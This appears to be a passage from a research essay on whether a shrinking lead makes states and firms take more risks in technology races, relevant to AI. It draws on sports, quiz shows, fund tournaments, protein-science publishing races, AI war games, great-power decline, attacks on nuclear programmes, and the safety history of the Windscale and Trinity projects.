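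This conflicts with the caution of weightlifters who had a rival close behind. How much competitors lose by being careful may explain the difference. But crashes are also a cruder measure of risk than announced weights. Drivers with similar results may spend more time near each other on the track, and could then crash more often without driving more recklessly.

Henrich Greve, who studies organisations, describes similar findings from a 2018 study of Formula One by Piezunka, Lee, Haynes and Bothner. Drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status. Collisions were also more common when the drivers were high in the standings and the season was nearly over. Two drivers who refuse to give way are more like two states in a crisis than like a state that neglects the safety of its own technology, so these collisions are better evidence of risk taken against a rival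 than of development risk.

Boyle and Shapira (2012), in *The Liability of Leading*, studied champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants sometimes bet part of their score before seeing a question. They used March and Shapira's idea that risk-taking depends on whether people focus on their target or on survival. Leaders focused on their target, while followers switched between target and survival. Boyle and Shapira concluded that leaders tend to take excessive risks to stay ahead. If leading states also focus on their target, they should take more risks as their lead shrinks.

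But a large bet can be a sensible way to defend a lead. Suppose that in the final round the leader has $20,000 and the nearest rival has $15,000. The rival can reach $30,000 by betting everything, so the leader has to bet more than $10,000 to be sure of winning with a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, the leader drops below $10,000 and loses to a rival who bet nothing. A leading power would face a similar choice if it thought its rival could overtake it in a single step.

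### How large a lead makes caution worthwhile

The size of the lead may explain why some leaders are cautious and others are not. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) modeled fund managers competing over several periods for the top place in a ranking. In their model, the best strategy for every manager is to take as much risk as possible until the final period. Then the leader should play safe if the lead is large enough, while everyone else should keep taking maximum risk. They found strong support for this prediction in data on real funds.

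A simple calculation shows why a smaller lead can make a leader bolder. Suppose all rivals start the final period equally far behind the leader, and each rival's result then follows its own bell curve. The leader can take as much risk as a rival or none. The table measures the lead in standard deviations of a rival's result.

| Lead | Number of rivals | Leader's chance of winning with no risk | Leader's chance of winning with full risk |
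|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 79% | 66% |
| 1 | 10 | 18% | 32% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 76% |

If a leader has ten rivals, at least one will probably do very well by luck, so a leader with a small advantage has to take risks and hope for luck too. A leader with only one rival does better by playing safe, however small the lead is. On this reasoning, a shrinking lead could make an AI company with many competitors reckless, but it should not have the same effect on a country with only one rival.

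The calculation assumes that playing safe doesn't lower the leader's average result. This is roughly true of a fund manager who switches to steadier investments with the same expected return, but not of a country that gives up months of progress to test its models. Such a country could lose a small lead even to a single rival. A fund that takes too much risk also doesn't harm the other funds, so managers in the contest have no reason to fear a shared disaster.

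### Rushing to publish first

Scientists who race to publish can save time by checking their work less, which resembles cutting a safety margin. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Every team deposits its results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. These scores let Hill and Stein measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

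They used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other researchers would cite each result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were over 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

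Promising proteins might have been harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible and who had less reason to care about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work also fell as proteins became more promising, but by less. Comparing them with other scientists, Hill and Stein estimate that competition alone lowered the quality of work on the most promising proteins by about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a cautious estimate because the publicly funded groups may have felt some competition too.

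Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared. Those who believed the project was very competitive planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This makes it more likely that competition caused the drop in quality among the protein results.

Scientists seem to have responded more to the competition they feared than to actual competition. When two teams actually raced to solve the same protein, their results were about as good as those for other proteins of similar complexity. Hill and Stein point out that teams usually can't see what their rivals are doing, so they have to guess at the risk of losing and act on that. In AI, officials' belief that their country's lead is shrinking could likewise weaken safety, even if the rival is much further behind than they think.

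However, these scientists rarely knew whether they were ahead or behind. The study is good evidence that rivalry makes people less careful, but it does not show whether a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality, whereas a country that lost control of a powerful AI system might not get a second attempt. Recovery usually took a whole new experiment, at a cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since the archive opened in 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

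### War games about AI

War games can give players the options a government has, including sabotage, negotiation and war. In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game with four teams, some of which represent governments such as China's and the United States'.

Across 43 games over four years, the game's developers found that the companies generally ended up racing each other. The players running those companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. These results support the idea that competition increases development risk, but they don't distinguish companies that were losing a lead from companies that were behind all along.

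In these games, the danger of war came from governments that thought they were falling behind, which sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, thought a state protecting a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack than its rivals. The games are not strong evidence against this view, because a player who orders an attack faces no real-world consequences.

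A RAND exercise comes closer to the position of a threatened leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. Participants met under a simulated national security adviser and recommended a course of action to the president. They first received intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to try to build AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

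Given the same news, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold China back, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Participants' recommendations also depended on how much they thought a country would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. They took more seriously options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Similarly, leaders in the formal models take more risks when losing would be worse for them.

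Participants who wanted to speed up did not always want fewer tests. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. Bypassing normal procedures is more worrying, because officials would have less time to discover that a company's claims were wrong or its system was dangerous.

Predd and colleagues show that American advisers could plausibly disagree about how to respond to a Chinese AGI programme. They cannot show that fear of China caused anyone to favour speed, because participants who already wanted to build AGI quickly had a reason to emphasise the Chinese threat. Every group also faced the same Chinese programme, so the study had no comparison group with a secure lead.

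A war game's results also depend on its script. The designers decide how fast the rival advances, how dangerous the technology is and how long a safety test takes. If they tell players that AGI will bring lasting power to whoever builds it first, many players will race for it, and the result will partly reflect the designers' assumption. Players also know they will not face voters or live through a war. Some may say what they think a tough adviser would say instead of what they would do themselves.

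War games are therefore better for showing which options and arguments might come up in a crisis than for estimating how often a government would choose each option. Designers could learn more by giving many teams the same scenario and changing only whether the American lead was stable or shrinking. If the teams with a shrinking lead chose to shorten safety tests more often, that would be direct evidence that fear of losing a lead increases development risk, at least in a game. Six teams would not be enough, because one persuasive participant can change a whole team's recommendation.

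## How declining great powers have behaved

The leaders of declining great powers faced real consequences for their decisions, unlike players in a war game. Studies of their choices seem to conflict. In one study, most declining powers cut back peacefully, but in another, three quarters of the rivalries between a ruling power and a rising one ended in war.

### How often decline has led to war

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of great powers by share of world output for at least five years. According to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary of the study, the declining state chose retrenchment, deliberately reducing its commitments and costs, in 11 to 15 of the 18 cases. War broke out around the time the state was overtaken in only one to four cases.

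Over five years, the declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 per cent. Their military spending rose by 2.2 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for other great powers. They were 26 per cent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Democracies retrenched about as often as other states did.

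MacDonald and Parent also argue that retrenchment works, because six of the 15 states that retrenched regained their old rank and none of the three others did. But even if retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries fell at random among the 18 cases, there would be a 27 per cent chance that none of those three would recover. There is much stronger evidence that retrenchment is common than that it restores a lost position.

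*Twilight of the Titans* (2018) covers 16 cases of great-power decline. Only two of the declining powers stuck to the status quo, according to a passage from the book quoted in The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019).

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, looked at a longer period and found far more war. His project's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (Belfer Center, 2015) lists 16 rivalries over 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them ended in war.

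That total combines wars started by either side. After Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519, Francis I of France, the ruling power, pushed his allies to invade Charles's lands. In 1630 the rising power, Sweden, attacked after a general serving the Habsburg emperor had planned a Baltic fleet. The general considered the fleet purely defensive, but the Swedish king treated it as a reason to strike first. Only the French case shows a leading power choosing war because it feared decline, though the Swedish case shows how a leader's precautions can alarm its rival.

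Allison's coding of the First World War is also open to dispute. His table, which the bank Investec reprints, lists Germany as the rising power and Britain, France and Russia as the ruling ones. Yet German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growth. Historian Philip Zelikow considers Allison's warnings overdrawn and dangerous because they present war as probable when it rarely is. In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), he finds MacDonald and Parent's argument more persuasive, although he objects to how they measure decline.

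In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland started mainly from great wars and dangerous crises, from ancient Greece to the Cuban missile crisis, and asked which state had brought them about. He usually found a strong state that expected to decline. This supports his theory, but it can't show how often decline leads to war, because states that declined without a war or crisis were unlikely to be in his sample.

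### Why the studies disagree

| Study | How cases were chosen | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDonald and Parent | Lasting loss of economic rank since 1870 | Retrenchment, and war close to the overtaking | 11 to 15 of 18 retrenched; 1 to 4 wars |
| Allison | A rising power threatened a ruling one, over 500 years | War during the rivalry | War in 12 of 16 |
| Copeland | Mainly major wars and severe crises | Which state brought them about | Usually a strong state expecting decline |

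MacDonald and Parent's list is based on falls in economic rank, which can go almost unnoticed, so it includes many changes that gave nobody a reason to fight. Allison's list favours rivalries that later generations remember as dangerous. His list of 16 cases is also incomplete, because his project has more candidates under review.

The rate of war a study finds also depends on how long a period it covers. MacDonald and Parent count wars close to the time when one power overtakes another, whereas Allison's entry for the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire includes wars from 1526 to 1699. If two great powers have a 2 per cent chance of going to war in any given year, they have a 10 per cent chance of war over five years and a 76 per cent chance over 70. The two studies could therefore report very different rates of war even if the rivals they cover were equally likely to fight in any given year.

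Zelikow objects that people act on their beliefs about decline, which economic output does not capture. By MacDonald and Parent's measure, neither the United States nor China has declined, so it misses American gloom in the 1970s and China's disastrous attempt at rapid industrialisation from 1958 to 1962. It also misses Germany's fear of Russia. Zelikow would rather list the occasions when a country seriously debated its own decline. That would be a better test of what fear does, and it could include fear of losing a single technology such as AI. Allison's project has a similar gap. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the project was still exploring ways to assess how changes in power affect perceptions of power.

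Zelikow expects that a list three times as long as his would still support MacDonald and Parent. His Chinese examples are mixed. During the crisis of 1958 to 1962, Mao Zedong's government completed its break with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution had weakened China again, Mao sought better relations with the United States.

### Britain and its two rivals

A declining power can also treat two rivals in opposite ways at the same time. Between 1895 and 1914, Britain made concessions to the United States while competing with Germany in a naval arms race.

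In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain protested, then agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to share control of a future canal across Central America. Two years later, a British judge sided with the Americans against Canada over the Alaskan border. Britain then withdrew most of its warships and soldiers from North America and the Caribbean.

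In 1898 and 1900, Germany passed laws to build a large battle fleet just across the North Sea from Britain. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany built similar ships. In 1909 a public scare about the pace of German building led Britain to order eight more in a single year. Talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912, largely because Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. Germany also turned down proposals by Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, to pause building for a year.

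The rivals' aims explain Britain's different responses to America and Germany better than the size of their economies, since America's economy was larger than Germany's and growing quickly. Britain could satisfy American demands about distant borders and canals without endangering itself, and it would have had great difficulty defending Canada. A German fleet that controlled the North Sea could have cut off the food imports Britain depended on.

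Britain could also rely on other countries. It made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. These agreements and its retreat from the Americas, where it gave way to the United States, let Britain concentrate ships near home and helped it compete with Germany. American officials who think losing the AI race would threaten the country's survival probably see China much as the British saw Germany. If they instead thought China mainly wanted a larger share of trade and prestige, the British concessions to the United States would be a closer precedent.

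### Germany in 1914

Germany had the strongest army in Europe in 1914, but Russia was enlarging its forces under a programme due to finish in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. The German foreign minister later said that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia became too strong.

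The civilian leader, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was worried too. On 7 July 1914, just after Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary in strong measures over the assassination of its archduke, he talked with his aide Kurt Riezler. Riezler wrote in a diary entry, which Zelikow quotes, that Russia's military power was growing rapidly and that Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, was weakening.

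Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered. Copeland argues that German leaders deliberately brought about a major war because they expected Russia to overtake them. Fritz Fischer, whose 1961 book reopened the debate in Germany, gave more weight to German ambitions to dominate Europe. Zelikow thinks that on 7 July Bethmann was only trying, without much thought, to support his ally, and was not planning a preventive war.

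Zelikow also attributes part of the danger to Russia's recovery. After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, improved relations with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. It had backed down in several Balkan crises between 1908 and 1913, but by 1914 its ministers felt strong enough to stand firm. In his account, Russia retrenched so successfully that it became bolder and frightened Germany.

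Fear seems to explain why German leaders accepted the risk of a great war better than it explains why the crisis began. The evidence of that fear is unusually good, because Riezler wrote down the chancellor's worries before anyone knew how the crisis would end. But fear of decline did not make every German leader impatient. At the December 1912 meeting, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for a delay of about 18 months to prepare the navy.

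### America after the nuclear monopoly

The United States faced a similar temptation after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Americans still had far more bombs, but their lead would probably shrink. Zelikow notes that Americans considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the country might have a duty to fight before the Soviet Union grew stronger. His administration ruled out preventive war in its official strategy the following year.

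NSC-68, a US government strategy review from 1950, gave practical and moral reasons against attacking the Soviet Union. It said that an atomic attack probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that the Soviet army would probably still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. An attack became still more dangerous as the Soviet arsenal grew.

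American officials went further in planning for an attack on China. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy worried a Chinese nuclear test would be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials did much more than discuss an attack, though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as talk.

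In April 1963 the heads of the US armed forces sent civilian officials a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage, a blockade, air attacks and the use of a small nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, advised that open force was unrealistic, although it would be more effective with Soviet cooperation. That July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb.

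In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men, and wanted to avoid another failure like the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. By mid-December, after Kennedy's death, the US armed forces had drawn up a plan for air attacks with conventional bombs. The plan needed many flights, which is probably why they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

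Robert Johnson, a specialist on East Asia at the State Department, questioned whether attacking China's nuclear sites was worth it. In a study finished in October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power for the indefinite future, because American forces could do far more damage to China than China could do in return. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the known sites would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, then rebuild underground, and that the Americans might not know where all the sites were.

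On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack alone and without provocation. They were still willing to consider joint action with the Soviet Union, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest when Bundy raised the subject ten days later. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

### Why no attack on China came

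Burr and Richelson give several reasons for this restraint. The Soviet Union would not help. President Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China and was running for re-election on a promise of peace. Robert Johnson's studies had made the threat look tolerable, although it is unclear how much of his work the president read. Since all these reasons favoured waiting, nobody can say which was decisive.

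Robert Johnson was right to doubt American knowledge of China's nuclear programme. The CIA expected China to use plutonium and thought that a plant at Baotou was producing it, but the first bomb used enriched uranium. A plant at Lanzhou had produced enriched uranium by January 1964, though American analysts still thought that August that the plant was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone that summer would probably have missed the material for the bomb. By August, satellites had photographed a tower at the test site, but analysts still expected no test before the end of the year.

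Kennedy called the threat of a Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone in his government had studied in detail what it would change. Once China had the bomb, its leaders behaved about as cautiously as Robert Johnson had predicted. Kennedy's fear came partly from overestimating what China would gain, and officials could also overestimate what a rival would gain from AI.

But the Chinese case is a weak precedent for a shrinking lead, because the United States had an enormous nuclear advantage over China, and on Levy's account a leader that far ahead has less reason to attack. After China's nuclear test, the Johnson administration used trade controls to try to keep advanced products out of the country's nuclear programme.

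### How often states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the other country before, the other country was highly autocratic, or the two countries' foreign policies differed widely. Communist China fitted this description, since it had fought the United States in Korea a decade earlier.

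States have planned attacks on nuclear facilities much more often than they have carried them out. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann) counted 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. As of January 2012, the only two in peacetime were Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) describes many attacks that states considered but did not carry out. India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at the last minute in the 1980s, and the United States chose a diplomatic agreement with North Korea over an attack in 1994.

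In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the media suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries have since bombed Iranian nuclear sites. This fits their forecast less well than their theory that earlier conflict makes such attacks more likely, because Israel and Iran had exchanged missile attacks in 2024.

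They also doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had spread its facilities over many places, and this judgement has held up better. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that five months of American and Israeli strikes had badly damaged the main sites, but that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reported that a Pentagon agency was hurrying to test weapons that might reach deeper underground.

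In explaining why states attack nuclear programmes, Fuhrmann and Kreps place most weight on relations between the two states and the target's type of government. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, find that a programme's progress and the intelligence about it explain more. In their model, without a deal, the threatened state watches the programme and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. It may attack too late, or attack a programme that was not close to success. A state watching an AI project could make either mistake more easily, because AI development has no equivalent of a nuclear test tower to look for.

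### When declining powers show restraint

MacDonald and Parent found that the faster a state declined, the more it retrenched. Great powers in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, compared with 1.75 for great powers in general. Powell concluded that a sudden shift in power makes war more likely, but both findings can be true because even a rapid fall in economic rank usually takes years to change who would win a war. German generals in 1914 expected a serious military change within three years. If AI could shift military power that quickly, MacDonald and Parent's peaceful cases would be less reassuring.

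Allies made restraint easier for Britain, which could leave some regions to other countries. Germany had a weakening ally and more reason to think its position would worsen. But allies can also draw a declining state into a war, as Austria-Hungary did with Germany.

A declining state also has less reason to fight if its rival is likely to treat it well. Shifrinson, in *Partnership or Predation?*, argues that the rival's treatment depends on whether the declining state could help it against other challengers, and on how strong the declining state's armed forces still are. He studied Britain in the late 1940s and the Soviet Union from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. According to Defence-in-Depth's *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (2018), supporting a declining state that can't help against other challengers wastes resources and may revive a competitor,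 so the rising state tries to gain at its expense. The rising state does so less aggressively if the declining one has strong armed forces. On this theory, China would have little reason to support a declining United States, but American military strength should make China cautious even if China led in AI.

Some rivals have made a deal after a sudden shift in their prospects. When Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, Spain's prospects overtook Portugal's, and the two countries came close to war. In 1494 they agreed on a line dividing the lands each could claim. Allison's case file attributes the agreement to their limited means, memories of an earlier war, and the pope's power to excommunicate a king who broke the peace. No authority could have enforced a naval agreement between Britain and Germany, and none could enforce an AI agreement today.

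The evidence on deterrence is less clear. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics suggest that fear of retaliation does not stop states from attacking nuclear programmes. But in a historical account, Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean sites partly because the military consequences looked too severe. The statistics count serious plans as well as attacks, which may explain the difference. A government might plan an attack despite the danger of retaliation, then decide not to carry it out because of that danger.

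These conditions all concern restraint towards a rival. MacDonald and Parent measured armies, budgets, alliances and disputes, and the other studies mainly recorded wars and attacks. None measured how carefully a declining state tested its own inventions. In 1950, the Truman administration rejected preventive war but pressed ahead with the hydrogen bomb. NSC-68 also called for a rapid military build-up, which suggests that a leading power that decides not to attack may be under more pressure to develop new weapons quickly.

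## How states under pressure treated safety in earlier technology races

The engineers and officials who built the first nuclear weapons left records of which precautions they took, which they dropped and who objected. They were developing a dangerous technology for governments that feared a rival, so their decisions are better evidence about development risk than decisions to go to war are.

Some of these programmes cut their safety margins badly, while others with the same fear spent time and money on safety. The worst cuts usually came when engineers had a fixed deadline, and fear of a rival was only one reason for those deadlines.

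### Britain's reactors at Windscale

Britain came out of the Second World War poor and anxious about its standing. Its scientists had helped the United States build the atomic bomb, but a 1946 American law stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb anyway. William Penney, who led the design work, thought a first-class power had to make one or suffer a serious loss of prestige. Britain was a declining power in general, but in nuclear weapons it was trying to catch up.

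The plutonium came from two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Each was a huge block of graphite with channels running through it. Workers pushed uranium into the channels in finned aluminium cartridges, and fans blew air past the fins and up a chimney more than 400 feet tall.

Engineers first planned to cool the piles with water, as the Americans did at Hanford in Washington State. But if a water-cooled reactor lost its water, the nuclear reaction would speed up, and American rules about distance from towns would have ruled out every site in England and Wales. Air cooling avoided that danger. It was also simpler, quicker to build and about 40 per cent cheaper, so this first decision did not require trading safety for speed.

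British scientists and engineers disagreed over whether the chimneys at Windscale needed filters. Terence Price, a young physicist, worked out what a fire in the pile would release into the air. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him nobody could filter two tons of air a second. John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, then visited the United States and came back convinced that the piles needed filters. By then the chimneys were so tall that builders had to put the filters at the top. Engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025). Cockcroft was partly mistaken, because the radioactive particles that had alarmed him in America turned out to come from a chemical plant, not a reactor. But the filters later held back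 much of the radioactive dust.

Over the next seven years, managers changed the piles in several ways.

| Date | Change | Reason | Effect on the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September 1950 | Workers cut a sixteenth of an inch off about a million cooling fins | The aluminium absorbed too many neutrons | The fins carried away less heat |
| From January 1953 | Operators periodically heated the graphite to release stored energy | Unexpected temperature rises in 1952 | Sudden releases became less likely, but each heating carried its own risk |
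| By October 1957 | The interval between heatings grew from 20,000 to 40,000 megawatt-days | Probably fewer interruptions to production | More energy could build up each time |
| From about 1955 | Operators loaded rods of lithium and magnesium, first 0.5 and then 0.65 inches thick | The hydrogen bomb needed tritium | Flammable metal entered the core |
| December 1956 | One-inch rods replaced them, without the lead lining or outer can | More tritium, and fear that the lead would melt | More flammable metal sat behind a single can |

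The best-documented trimming of the fins on Windscale's fuel cartridges came before the first British atomic test. Lowry (2017) explains that the timetable was too tight to send the cartridges back to the factory that made them, so a team cut the fins by hand at Windscale. Some popular accounts instead connect the trimming with the later rush for a hydrogen bomb.

The stored energy, called Wigner energy, came from the graphite. Neutrons knock its atoms out of place, and the displaced atoms hold energy that can escape suddenly as heat. In 1952 both piles grew hot while they were shut down. Closing them for good would have delayed the British weapons programme by up to four years, so managers kept them running and used controlled heating to release the energy.

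Nobody could monitor the whole core during these heatings. The assistant manager asked for enough thermometers to measure temperatures throughout it, but received 66 for the graphite and 20 for the uranium, in a pile with more than 3,400 fuel channels. Scientists attended the first two or three heatings, then left the job to the operators. The operators' written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words, according to the nuclear safety specialist David Mosey, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International.

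### The hydrogen bomb deadline and the fire

In 1954 Winston Churchill's government decided to build a hydrogen bomb, after American tests showed how powerful such weapons could be. Key Military's *Did Britain Dupe the World?* reports that Churchill felt Britain could not expect to keep its influence as a world power without the most modern weapons. He also wanted influence over Washington, which he feared might act rashly. *The Nuclear Certificate* quotes the French writer Raymond Aron, who thought Britain was seeking a "certificate of grandeur" to replace the fleets and colonies that once marked a great power.

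Several ministers objected to the decision, and some of them saw the weapon as an instrument of genocide, according to a comment published by Canterbury Christ Church University. Hansard (1954), the official record of debates, shows that in April 1954 Clement Attlee, the leader of the opposition, asked Parliament to support arms control talks between the American, Soviet and British leaders. Churchill wanted both the bomb and a summit with the Soviet Union.

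Britain was hurrying to test a hydrogen bomb because the Americans and Russians had begun discussing limits on nuclear tests that might take effect in 1958. If a ban arrived before the test, Britain might never get the bomb. Hydrogen bombs use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and Britain had no time to build a new reactor to make it, so the operators at Windscale filled the piles with rods that burned easily. The rods of December 1956 had four times the cross-section of the first ones.

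On 7 October 1957 operators began a controlled heating of Pile 1. The next morning the temperature seemed to be falling in most of the core, so they heated it again. By 10 October, uranium in the core was red hot. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, looked down through the inspection holes at the top of the pile and judged that about 120 channels were on fire. Carbon dioxide did not put the fire out. On 11 October he had water pumped in despite the risk of an explosion, then shut off the air, and the fire died.

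The government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres around the site. An official estimate in 1988 put eventual cancer deaths at about 100, but later studies of local people have found no increase in thyroid cancer from the fire.

Penney's inquiry committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the published summary of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It concluded that the second heating was the primary cause of the accident and that a uranium cartridge had probably failed first, though it could not rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge. If uranium started the fire, the demand for tritium did not directly cause it, although burning magnesium may have made it worse.

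### Pressure or ignorance

The main rival explanation is that the British did not understand their reactors. Pomfret, in *Safety and Dose Management During Decommissioning of a Fire Damaged Nuclear Reactor*, writes that the designers knew neutrons would make graphite expand but did not know that it would store energy. On this account they made an honest mistake, and more time would not have corrected it unless someone had thought to check for stored energy.

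Other evidence suggests that British scientists had heard of the danger and underrated it. William Marley, a British physicist who had worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, warned that stored energy could make a fire worse. Edward Teller, a leading American weapons physicist, visited Britain in 1948 and warned that a release might set the fuel alight. The British scientists thought the risk was small compared with that of a water-cooled reactor. They might have judged better with American data, but a 1946 US law kept most of it from them.

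Ignorance explains less after 1952, because by then the operators knew that the graphite stored energy, and managers knew that they could remove the danger by giving up plutonium for several years. They still did not fully understand the energy releases. Pomfret thinks small pockets of graphite had probably kept their energy through earlier heatings and had received up to 80,000 megawatt-days of irradiation, twice the planned interval between heatings. Managers could have shut the reactor down until they understood it, but the pressure for plutonium and tritium made that very difficult. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of the accident, concluded that it "had become inevitable" before the operators made the decisions for which the government blamed them.

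Fear of losing the American partnership also affected what happened after the fire. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, was negotiating to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. He kept Penney's report secret because the failings it identified could have endangered the talks, according to Richard Wakeford, a journal editor quoted in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017). On 8 November 1957 Macmillan told Parliament that the fire had started during routine maintenance (Hansard, 1957). The same day, Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb. The Americans agreed to cooperate the following year, and the public did not see the full report until 1988.

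The fire nonetheless made British practice safer, because it prompted the government to shut down the second pile and create an independent nuclear inspectorate. Windscale is good evidence that fear of losing status can make a state reduce its safety margins, because the reductions are visible in the cartridges and operating rules as well as in the accident. It is weaker evidence about leading states, since Britain was years behind both the United States and the Soviet Union.

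### Trinity

The United States began its wartime bomb project because it feared that Germany was ahead, but it still took some expensive precautions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, put the Hanford reactors at least 50 miles from any town of more than 50,000 people and had a four-lane road built for evacuating the area. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactors, gave the first one 2,004 fuel channels, although the physicists had asked for 1,500. In September 1944 a by-product of the reaction began absorbing neutrons and shut the reactor down. Engineers restored power by loading fuel into the spare channels, which prevented a delay of months.

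Scientists had also worried since 1942 that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Teller suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release more heat, until the reaction spread around the world. This could happen only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. Hans Bethe, the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, soon found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller reached the same conclusion in a fuller report, but added that the argument was complex, lacked satisfactory experimental support and deserved further work. The version they issued is dated August 1946, a year after the first explosion.

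The physicists were right, and the danger they considered was far more extreme than anything at Windscale. But everyone who could check their calculations worked on the secret project to build the bomb. Secrecy ruled out an outside review, which might have caught a mistake.

Fear of Germany cannot explain the timing of the July 1945 atomic test. An American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. *The Nuclear Certificate* quotes a February 1945 diary entry in which Edward Appleton, a senior British scientific official, said that the Allies would certainly have known about a German plant of the necessary size. By April the Americans had already planned to test in July and bomb Japan in August, and they did not slow down when Germany, the original threat, surrendered in May.

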